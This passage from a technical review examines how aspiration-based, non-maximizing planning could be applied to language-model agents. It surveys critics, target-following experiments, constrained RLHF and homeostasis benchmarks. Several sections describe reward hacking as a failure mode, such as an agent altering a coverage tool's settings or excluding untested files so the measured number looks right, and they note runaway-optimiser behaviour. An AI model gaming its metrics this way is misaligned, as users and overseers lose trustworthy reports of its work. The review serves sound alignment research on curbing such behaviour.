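Its leader has since also worked on a different objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. Someone who can reach any of eight separate goals with certainty has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. Goals the person can reach only with some probability add less. The formula for total power gives more weight to people who have little power.

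The system maximizes "softly", choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. This is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves out something important, but it still departs from SatisfIA's working hypothesis against maximization.

The experiment used a table of values in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Heitzig and Potham expect the part of their method that models human behavior to work with neural networks. They are less sure about the part that trains the robot, because the robot's behavior and its estimates of human power depend on each other. They call for tests in large environments with agents that use neural networks.

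The follow-up by Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives parts of the formula from explicit requirements. One requirement is that no gain in power for one person can make up for certain losses to another who is equally powerful. The paper also illustrates the likely behavior with a few typical situations.

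## What the method would need from a language-model agent

The most capable agents of 2026 are language models connected to tools. Such an agent works in turns. The model reads all the text so far and writes a response, usually with a command such as running a program or opening a web page, and the tool's output then becomes part of the text. No published agent of this kind seems to use the aspiration-based planning algorithm, but each part of the algorithm has a natural counterpart:

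| Planning algorithm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| State | The context, meaning the task and all the text so far |
| Actions | A few candidate turns that the model drafts |
| Measured quantity | A number such as test coverage or money spent |
| Reward | The change in this number during one turn |
| Reference policies | Two ways of carrying on, for example the same model with instructions to be brief or to be thorough |
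| Ends of an action's feasibility interval | Two critics' estimates of the final number after each candidate turn |

A language-model agent meets one condition of the proof with almost no extra work. Its context only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, and limits on the context's length keep the number of possible contexts finite. The critics can also use everything the agent has observed, unless the agent saves space by replacing older text with a summary that omits something important.

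### An example with a target of 0.80

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its automated tests. Suppose a programmer wants a coverage of 0.80, and the model drafts two candidate turns. Candidate B writes tests for the main functions only, and the critics give it the interval [0.40, 0.70]. Candidate C sets up tests for every file, and its interval is [0.85, 0.98]. Neither interval contains the target, so clipping gives action-aspirations of 0.70 and 0.85. The agent chooses C with probability

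p = (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.85 − 0.70) = 2/3

and B otherwise. If the critics are right, coverage averages 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.70 = 0.80 over many runs, although no single run aims for 0.80. After C, the agent follows the lower reference policy for the rest of the task, and after B it follows the upper one.

A third candidate, A, with the interval [0.60, 0.90], would avoid this. The target lies two thirds of the way up, so λ is 2/3. Suppose the next tool output is equally likely to show that the program is hard to test, which changes the interval to [0.50, 0.80], or easy to test, which changes it to [0.70, 1.00]. The agent then aims for 0.70 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, which again averages 0.80.

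As in continuous control, the agent can examine only a sample of the possible actions. If all its drafts resemble B, it has no over-achieving action and will fall short, so it can draw more drafts from the upper reference policy. The upper bound for the current context is an average over that policy's turns, so some of those turns must have an upper end at least that high, and the agent will eventually draw one. If it instead lacks an under-achieving action, it can draw drafts from the lower reference policy.

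### Which tasks have a number to aim for

Coverage, cost and running time are easy to measure, but there is no agreed measure of how useful a summary is or how fair a reply to a complaint is. A second language model could grade the result from 0 to 10, but the target would then be set in terms of that model's grades, which may not match what the user wants. If a task either succeeds or fails, the natural measure is the probability of success, but a target of 80% would make the agent deliberately fail one time in five, which hardly anyone wants.

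Targets make more sense for quantities such as the size and cost of the work. A user might want a bug fixed in at most 50 changed lines for at most ten dollars. The algorithm for several quantities suits such requests, and *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* also suggests splitting complex tasks into subtasks on two or more levels. Each chapter of a research report, for instance, could have its own range for length and cost, while its quality remained unmeasured.

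As with the apples, a correct average is little use to someone who runs a task only once. With candidates B and C, the programmer gets a coverage of about 0.70 or about 0.85, not the average. The average matters more to a company that runs thousands of tasks on a fixed budget.

SatisfIA defines aspirations broadly enough to include limits on how much results vary between runs. In one example, a spacecraft should be at a certain point on average, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km. The proved algorithm controls only averages, but a designer could add the square of the final coverage as a second quantity. For a target of 0.80 and a standard deviation of at most 0.05, the average square must not exceed 0.80² + 0.05² = 0.6425. Mixing B and C gives at least 0.645, which is too high, so the agent would have to find something like candidate A. This requires three reference policies and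 six value functions, and it works only if some mixture of the reference policies meets both requirements.

### Critics for long text

Critics used to be a standard part of training language models. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the model and reinforces whatever turns out better than the critic predicted. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such critics were. They had a model with 7 billion parameters complete partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, 256 times each, and compared the success rates with the critic's estimates. At best, about 65% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the measured rate. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of the training. It still looked well trained by explained variance, a standard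 measure of critic quality.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of fresh continuations, normally nine from each step. This works well when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, but at a true success rate of 0.5, the average of nine continuations is typically off by 0.17. Reducing this error to 0.03 takes about 256 continuations. An aspiration-based agent with four candidates and two reference policies would then need 2,048 continuations before every turn.

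Tools make this harder. The agent would have to restore files before each continuation, and it could not take back a payment or an email. Even for plain text, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that feeding a partial text back into a model is not always equivalent to resuming the original run.

Many developers dropped the critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. This is enough to train a maximizer, but it gives no estimate of what is still achievable halfway through a task.

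Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that ordinary critics fail partly because they must produce a number in a single pass through the network. Some value functions require a longer chain of computation than one pass allows, so a larger network helps little. In their experiments, critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors. They instead use a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. This lowered the mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053 on familiar mathematics problems and from 0.058 to 0.030 on science questions unlike its training data.

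A mean squared error of 0.053 means a typical error of about 0.23, which is larger than the width of candidate C's interval. Whole-number scores are also too coarse to express an interval like [0.85, 0.98].

Shan and colleagues also found that a critic needs information about the model whose success it is predicting. Without special training, GPT-5's error fell from 0.164 to 0.129 when the prompt described that model's size and average success. This information matters even more for an aspiration-based agent, because its two critics receive the same text and differ only in the reference policy they evaluate. A designer might use one reasoning critic for both policies and name the relevant policy in the prompt, but would still have to train the critic on results from each.

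Critics have since returned to agent training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In tests on a smaller model, replacing the critic with a running average of recent rewards lowered accuracy on a mathematics competition from 97.3% to 79.8%. The critic's poor initialization was a major bottleneck, which the team overcame by pretraining it on far more data.

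The planning algorithm compares whole turns, so it needs an estimate for each candidate turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a turn as a single action and trains its critic at that level. Hou and colleagues got worse results with turn-level values than with a value for every token, the small unit of text that a model generates at each step. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one critic to estimate both kinds of value. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 95.5% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 76.0% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In tests with a smaller model, a critic with only 2 of the original network's 28 layers led to higher success rates than the full-sized one, so critics don't have to use much compute.

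All these studies judge a critic mainly by how well the trained agent performs, which doesn't establish that the critic's estimates are the right size. VETTA's turn-level values also discount the future by 5% per turn, so a success 20 turns away counts for only 0.36 of its full value. A critic for final coverage would have to use no discounting. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does check its estimates against separate attempts at the same task, but it examines only relative values.

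Research on confidence comes closer. For tasks that succeed or fail, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) shows that learning a policy's value function amounts to learning a calibrated prediction of its success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state, with every action, how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward is

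1 − (c − Y)²

which is highest on average when c equals the true probability. In ALFWorld, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The agent had mainly learned to recognize, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is what choosing between candidate turns requires. One version of the reward also adds a small bonus for avoiding extreme answers. With that bonus, the answer that maximizes expected reward for a true probability p is (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent that will succeed 90% of the time does best by reporting 79%. A designer who wants calibrated values would have to remove the bonus or correct for it.

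A critic could also take the model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a small two-layer network to predict the quality of an answer from the activations before the model writes anything. It separated easy from hard questions well on several datasets. Two such networks, one for each reference policy, would need little compute. However, the tests covered short questions rather than long tasks with tools, and a network can sort questions into two groups without producing calibrated values.

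### A fixed rule around a trained model

SatisfIA's working hypothesis is that programmers must write the core decision algorithm themselves rather than let it emerge from training. The aim is to know the principles of the agent's decisions in advance and, ideally, prove things about them. This rules out an agent that is a single trained network, as most language-model agents are. It allows a modular agent with a learned world model, as long as a fixed program makes the decisions.

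The most faithful design is therefore a hard-coded selector around a language model. The model drafts the candidate turns, the critics estimate their intervals, and an ordinary program does the clipping, draws the random number and rescales the aspiration. This preserves every step of the algorithm. The agent has an explicit aspiration at every turn, can report that a target looks infeasible, and can use safety criteria to choose among suitable candidates. The accuracy of the average depends on the critics' estimates, but the designer can log these and compare them with the results.

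### A reward for closeness to the target

A developer could instead train the model itself to hit the target, for example with the reward −(G − target)², where G is the return. This needs no critics or selector once training is over. But the average reward is

−(average of G − target)² − variance of G

so the agent also gains by making its returns less variable. It may then accept a wrong average in exchange for more consistent results, as DηN would in Dumas's counterexample.

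Unlike an aspiration-based agent, this agent has a reason to take extreme measures to make one exact result certain. For example, it might change the coverage tool's settings until the tool reports exactly 0.80. It would also be maximizing a function of what happens in the world, which SatisfIA rules out.

The developer could reward only the average return by scoring attempts in groups, which GRPO already generates. If J is the average return, the gradient of −(J − target)² is −2(J − target) times the gradient of J. Training therefore raises the average when it is below the target, lowers it when it is above, and stops changing it at the target. This restores the original goal for the training tasks, but the trained network still has no feasibility intervals and no aspiration that anyone can inspect.

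In either version, the trained network may not do what the reward asks. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the opposite belief the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and split the shortfall from the ideal solution into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

In practice, a trained network has some approximation error, estimation error and optimization error. The approximation error exists because no setting of the network's parameters represents the ideal solution exactly. The estimation error comes from training on a limited sample of situations, and the optimization error comes from stopping the search before it finds the best parameters.

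This alone proves little about targets, because an agent that averages 0.801 instead of 0.80 also violates the assumption, and no user would mind. The estimation error is more worrying, since many rules can fit the same training data. If all the training programs are about the same size, the network may learn to write 40 tests and stop. That might give coverage of 0.80 in training but 0.30 on a much larger program.

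The critics around a hard-coded selector are also trained networks, so Maier and colleagues' argument applies to them. But their errors are easier to find than those of a single network, for which the designer sees only the final return. If a critic overestimates coverage on large programs, the designer can check its estimates turn by turn and use the error formula to predict the resulting miss.

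### A target in the prompt

The easiest option is to tell the model to stop at 80% coverage. This preserves the model's ordinary behavior and requires no training, but it uses nothing from the algorithm except the target. The model may treat 80% as a minimum, and if the target is infeasible, the user has to rely on the model to detect that.

This could still work well for coverage. The agent can measure coverage after each turn and stop when it is close enough, much like an agent using the hard update in an environment where it can still correct its course. The approach is much weaker for quantities that are known only at the end or that depend on a large chance event.

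A prompt can also support a selector by changing which candidates are available. Instructions to aim for about 80% should produce more drafts like candidate A, but the selector's fixed rule would still choose among the candidates.

### When the candidates come from a maximizer

If reinforcement learning has already taught the model to maximize coverage, the selector may have no harmless option. All four drafts may be steps towards the same exploit, such as excluding untested files from the measurement. The model has also made most of the decision by reducing a vast number of possible turns to four, so on a strict reading of the hard-coding requirement, it is part of the decision algorithm.

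The best reply is that a selector cannot be much more dangerous than the model that writes its drafts. Suppose that in every context at most a fraction ε of the model's drafts are dangerous, and the selector considers at most n drafts per turn. The chance that any of these drafts is dangerous is then at most nε per turn, or nTε over T turns, however wrong the critics are. With ε = 1/100,000, four drafts per turn and 50 turns, this is at most 0.2%. SatisfIA mentions a related method, quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in some base distribution instead of searching for the best action.

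If 30% of the drafts are dangerous, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. A selector can therefore preserve a model's mildness but can't make a maximizer mild. The bound also doesn't cover harmful plans in which each turn looks harmless.

This is a reason to take candidates from a model that imitates people, or at least from one whose training never rewarded the measured quantity. But such a model can perform very poorly. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.8% of the ALFWorld tasks before reinforcement learning on them. If both reference policies were that weak, a target of 80% would be far outside the feasibility interval.

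If a maximizer writes the drafts, a selector can still help as long as the drafts differ enough. For example, one draft might be ordinary work whose interval contains the target, and another might be an exploit that is predicted to give full coverage. A maximizer would choose the exploit, but the selector can choose the ordinary draft. The designer can also add fixed candidates, such as stopping or asking the user. But training tends to make drafts more alike. In one of Hathidara's training setups, which also rewarded copying recorded actions, the randomness of the model's word choice fell roughly sixfold.

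Even a harmless-looking draft can reintroduce maximization by delegating work, for example by asking another agent to get as much coverage as possible. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent could cause others to maximize, but leaves the problem outside the project's current scope. In a language-model agent, the selector could partly address this by rejecting any delegation that doesn't give the other agent a target of its own.

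## Experiments that give language models targets or thresholds

Nobody seems to have run the aspiration-based algorithm with a language model, but several research groups have given language models a number to hit, exceed or stay below. Most of these numbers describe a single text, such as its length or how angry it sounds. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness comes from the model's own choices. An agent acting in the world also faces chance events it can't control, such as a late bus, and rescaling is meant to handle those. Experiments on single texts can therefore test critics and the ability to follow a requested number, but they hardly test aspiration propagation.

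### Thinking for a set number of tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning often gives better answers but costs more. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce as much text as the user requests. They added an instruction to think for N tokens to each training problem, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If the model generates n tokens, its reward is

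(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − n|

The target is an exact length, and the model still maximizes accuracy. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, so the model gains from a miss of that size whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points.

The tests used requests of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. In the table, the error for single answers is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight:

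| Tasks | Error of the average length | Error of single answers | Average, after 500 more training steps | Single answers, after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

Target fulfilment concerns the average, and on mathematics the model's average came close to the target. On general knowledge the two errors are almost equal, so the answers mostly missed in the same direction, presumably by being too short. The errors were largest when the requested length was long. A likely reason is that the model learned to follow the target on mathematics, the only subject in its training data, and this carried over only in part. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest instead that long reasoning is of little use for general-knowledge questions, but this explanation is less likely because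 the training reward penalizes an answer that is too short even when the extra length is useless.

An older method, S1, controls the length of the reasoning with a fixed rule: it cuts the reasoning off when the budget runs out, or inserts the word "Wait" to make the model continue. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than S1. The hard-coded designs that SatisfIA prefers could have a similar weakness, although a selector that chooses between complete turns would not interrupt the model mid-reasoning.

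Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats N as a ceiling and earns more for a correct answer the further it stays below N, up to a limit. It matched the accuracy of a comparable model without length control, often with far fewer tokens than the exact version. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) adopts both rewards for a larger model, with budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The model first trained for about 300 steps with the exact target, which is how it learned to control its length. It then trained for about 100 steps with the ceiling and learned to save tokens where it could.

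Length is unusually easy to control because the model produces every token itself and can adjust until the end, so even the hard update would work here.

### Setting the strength of an attribute

Targets are harder to hit for qualities such as anger, which have no natural unit. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, asked language models for ten levels each of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other four, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A difference of 100 points means the higher-rated response should win 64% of comparisons.

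Their main measure compares the average rating at each level with the intended rating, so it sweeps over ten targets. When GPT-4 received the request in its prompt, its average error was between 0.45 and 0.79, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale. Individual responses to the same request typically varied by a little over one step, but by more than three for conciseness.

These results depended on testing the descriptions on each model. For each model and attribute, the team tried 20 descriptions on separate questions and kept the ten that worked best. For level 3 of formality, the best description for GPT-4 was "Highly Inappropriate", a phrase useful only for getting the right result from that model. When the team used one fixed list for all attributes, with words like "somewhat" and "very", GPT-4's error rose to between 1 and 2 steps, and to about 7 for conciseness. Descriptions chosen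 with the help of other models also worked less well. Anyone who puts a target in a prompt therefore has to measure how that particular model responds to it.

Zhou and colleagues also tried editing the models' internal activations, which worked no better than prompting. *Beyond Steering* (2025) evaluates the same kind of control for concepts such as humor and persuasiveness, and notes that control becomes harder with several concepts at once.

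### A critic that reads unfinished text

*Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) aims for exact scores on five attributes at once, each on a scale from 0 to 4, without maximizing anything else. One target is 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

Their method includes a critic, a small network that predicts the finished text's scores from the language model's activations partway through generation. At every token, the program scales the predicted score V and the target τ to lie between 0 and 1, then shifts the activations in the direction that reduces (V − τ)² before the model continues.

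The team tested two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets, with two targets for each. They counted only responses that had missed the target without intervention. With the method, 6.6% to 30.7% of these responses matched the target exactly on all five attributes, compared with 2.2% to 9.5% for prompting. Because an exact match on all five is a strict test, the remaining distance to the target is more informative. With the method, this distance was 1.4 to 2.8 points in total, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per attribute. The intervention reduced the total from 2.95 to 1.95 in the best case, but only from 2.19 to 2.16 in the worst.

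This is the most direct test so far of using a critic to steer a language model to a numerical target, and the results are modest. The critic estimates the score the text will get if the model continues as usual, but not the lowest and highest scores still achievable, so the program can't detect when a target is out of reach. The program also searches for activations that the critic scores at the target, and the critic may be wrong about some of them. A selector that only chooses among ordinary drafts would have fewer opportunities to pick something the critic scores wrongly.

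### A guaranteed range inside the network

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) set a range instead of an exact value and prove that their method always reaches that range. However, the range applies to a score computed from the model's activations, not to a score of the finished text.

The method trains a linear probe for each layer of the network. The probe multiplies each number in the layer's activation by a weight and adds up the results, in order to predict an attribute such as toxicity. If the score is outside the range, the program makes the smallest change to the activation that brings it to the nearer end. Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 1 and 1, and the weights are 3 and 4. The score is 7. If the range is 0 to 2, the program adds

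(2 − 7) / (3² + 4²) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8)

The new activation is (0.4, 0.2), and its score is exactly 2. The rule works like clipping in the planning algorithm.

In experiments with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' scores landed in the requested range every time. Higher requested scores also led to more toxic or negative texts, but the share of such texts did not match the request, and even the most extreme settings did not change every text. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked much better. When the prompts were computer code, which was not in the probes' training data, the average probability that the output was Spanish fell from 0.91 to 0.29 for Gemma, but only from 0.99 to 0.89 for Llama.

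The guarantee would extend to the text if the probe were right about every activation the model can reach, but Cheng and Amo Alonso say this is rarely true. They add that errors in the probe and in the arithmetic make a guarantee on the text impossible in practice when the target is exact. The apple robot with the wrong bus probability has the same problem, since it meets its target perfectly in its own model but misses it in reality.

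### Maximizing one score above a minimum for another

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to text generation. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. To find a minimum for harmlessness, the team grouped responses by their scores from a harmlessness model, which ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the team saw little need to push scores above −12.

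SITAlign generates a text one token at a time:

1. The language model proposes ten candidate tokens.
2. For each candidate and each score, the program estimates the score of the finished text by sampling continuations.
3. It computes a price w for each minimum, which is zero if the text would meet the minimum anyway. This is a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained reinforcement learning.
4. It multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp[(helpfulness + w × harmlessness) / β], rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token. A larger β keeps the text closer to what the model would have written anyway.

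Suppose two candidates have equal original probabilities, and β is 1. Candidate A has an estimated helpfulness of 0.9 and harmlessness of 0.2, and candidate B has 0.6 and 0.8. The minimum for harmlessness is 0.5. With w = 0, the program would pick A with probability 0.57, for an average harmlessness of 0.46. With w = 0.5, it picks each candidate half the time, since 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 are both 1, and the average harmlessness is exactly 0.5.

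If it picks A, the expected harmlessness drops to 0.2. The program applies the same minimum again at the next token, much like the recursive limits Ho and colleagues propose for their rover. But by then there may be no continuation harmless enough to meet it.

The main comparison is with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model, and the team set the minimum so that SITAlign would win or tie half of the comparisons on harmlessness. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was then 22.3% higher than MOD's. With humor in place of harmlessness, the gain was about 10%. MOD did better on harmlessness and humor, as one would expect, because it keeps trying to raise those scores. Raising SITAlign's minimum made the responses less helpful, and beyond a certain point it no longer made them noticeably more harmless.

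The paper also proves two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal policy. They apply to a combined quantity, the Lagrangian:

helpfulness − β × (distance from the original model) + w × (harmlessness − minimum)

The first bound assumes that the program knows the right prices. It is small if the ideal policy writes texts similar to those of the original model. The second covers the error from computing the prices with a shortcut formula, and is

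Λ (βc + largest minimum)

where Λ is the largest possible price and c is a constant. If Λ is 1 and the minimum is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound allows a shortfall of at least 0.5, which is half the scale. Even a tight bound on the Lagrangian would not ensure that the text meets the minimum. With w = 0.5, a loss of 0.2 in harmlessness costs only 0.1, and an extra 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for it. Neither bound includes a term for errors in the sampled scores.

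SITAlign has the same structure as a hard-coded selector around a language model. It shows that such a selector can work token by token, but that this takes a lot of computation. With two scores and one continuation per estimate, a text of 100 tokens requires 2,000 continuations.

SITAlign is weaker evidence about non-maximizing agents, because it still maximizes helpfulness and only the distance from the original model limits this. If the helpfulness score has a flaw, the minimum for harmlessness may not prevent the program from exploiting the flaw. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces this problem.

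### Aiming for the point where a score stops helping

Developers often train chat models to maximize the score from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a text. Raising the score improves the text up to a point, after which the text gets worse, for instance because the model becomes wordy or invents facts to sound like an expert. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the score where this decline begins the proxy point and use it as a target.

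They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. One measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by an average of other automatic measures instead of human ratings. When they trained the model on either score alone, quality first rose and then fell. The best combination of the two scores differed from their separate proxy points because the scores are correlated.

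This makes early stopping a poor remedy when there are several reward models, since each may reach its proxy point at a different time. Moskovitz and colleagues instead give each score its own Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts until the average score satisfies a condition. They compare four versions:

| Version | Condition on each average score | What is still maximized |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Equal to the target | Nothing |
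| ξ-PPO | Equal to the target | Similarity to the original model |
| μ-PPO | At least the target | Similarity to the original model |
| All-PPO | At most the target | The weighted sum of the scores |

PPO-SAT and ξ-PPO pursue a target in the same sense as an aspiration-based agent, because the average score over many texts should equal a given value. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their approach keeps each score within its useful range and improves the quality of the text. The study is especially relevant to SatisfIA's motive because it also tests whether hitting the target leads to a better result by a separate standard, while the other text experiments mostly test whether a model hits the target.

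The target is hard to find. The team either ran several full training runs and compared the scores with the quality measure, or searched for the proxy points during a single run by checking the quality measure at regular intervals. For a large chat model, each check would require new human ratings. The average score could also be at the proxy point even if some texts score far above it and others far below.

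As with other methods that use Lagrange multipliers, the theoretical guarantees apply to the average over the policies from a training run, not to the final policy, and only in idealized cases. The guarantees for neural networks are weaker.

A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), uses the method as a baseline, with a single language model as the reward model. It estimates the proxy point several times and takes the most cautious result. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers related remedies, including bounded rewards, budgets for how far training may change the model, and warning signs that developers can use to decide when to stop. These remedies limit how hard a model optimizes, but they don't specify a return for it to reach.

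### Holding a level over many actions

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) comes closest to the situation of an aspiration-based agent, because the model's actions affect what it has to deal with next. It places language models in simple simulated environments for many steps, mainly to test homeostasis, the task of keeping a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. In some tasks the model has to do this for one quantity, and in others for several at once. Another task is to balance objectives that have no upper limit.

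The models began to fail at different points in a run, but their actions afterward usually followed a typical pattern. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta compare this behavior to that of the runaway maximizers in older discussions of AI safety.

Homeostasis is stricter than target fulfilment because the right average isn't enough. An agent that keeps a patient's temperature at 35°C half the time and at 39°C the other half averages 37°C but fails at homeostasis. Homeostasis is also easier in one way, because an agent that observes the level at every step can correct its course without critics. Badly calibrated value estimates therefore can't explain these failures. The models apparently stopped acting on the target they had been given.

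This is evidence against relying on a target in the prompt for long tasks, even though prompts work fairly well for single texts. A hard-coded selector would at least keep track of the target, although it can't make a maximizer mild. The latest version of BioBlue is from February 2026, and models released since then may do better. No 2026 study seems to have tested whether an agent with real tools stops once it reaches its target, such as a user's request for 80% test coverage and no more.

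| Experiment | Target | Responsive environment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Exact length or a ceiling | No | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | One of ten levels | No | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exact scores on five attributes | No | None |
| LiSeCo | A range | No | The probes' scores lie in the range |
| SITAlign | A minimum | No | A bound on the Lagrangian |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | An exact average, a minimum or a maximum | No | For the average of many policies, in idealized cases |
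| BioBlue | A level at every step | Yes | None |

No experiment has both a responsive environment and a guarantee. None of the three guarantees covers the return of the finished agent, either. LiSeCo's guarantee covers the activations, SITAlign's allows extra helpfulness to offset a missed minimum, and the one that Moskovitz and colleagues cite applies to a mixture of policies.
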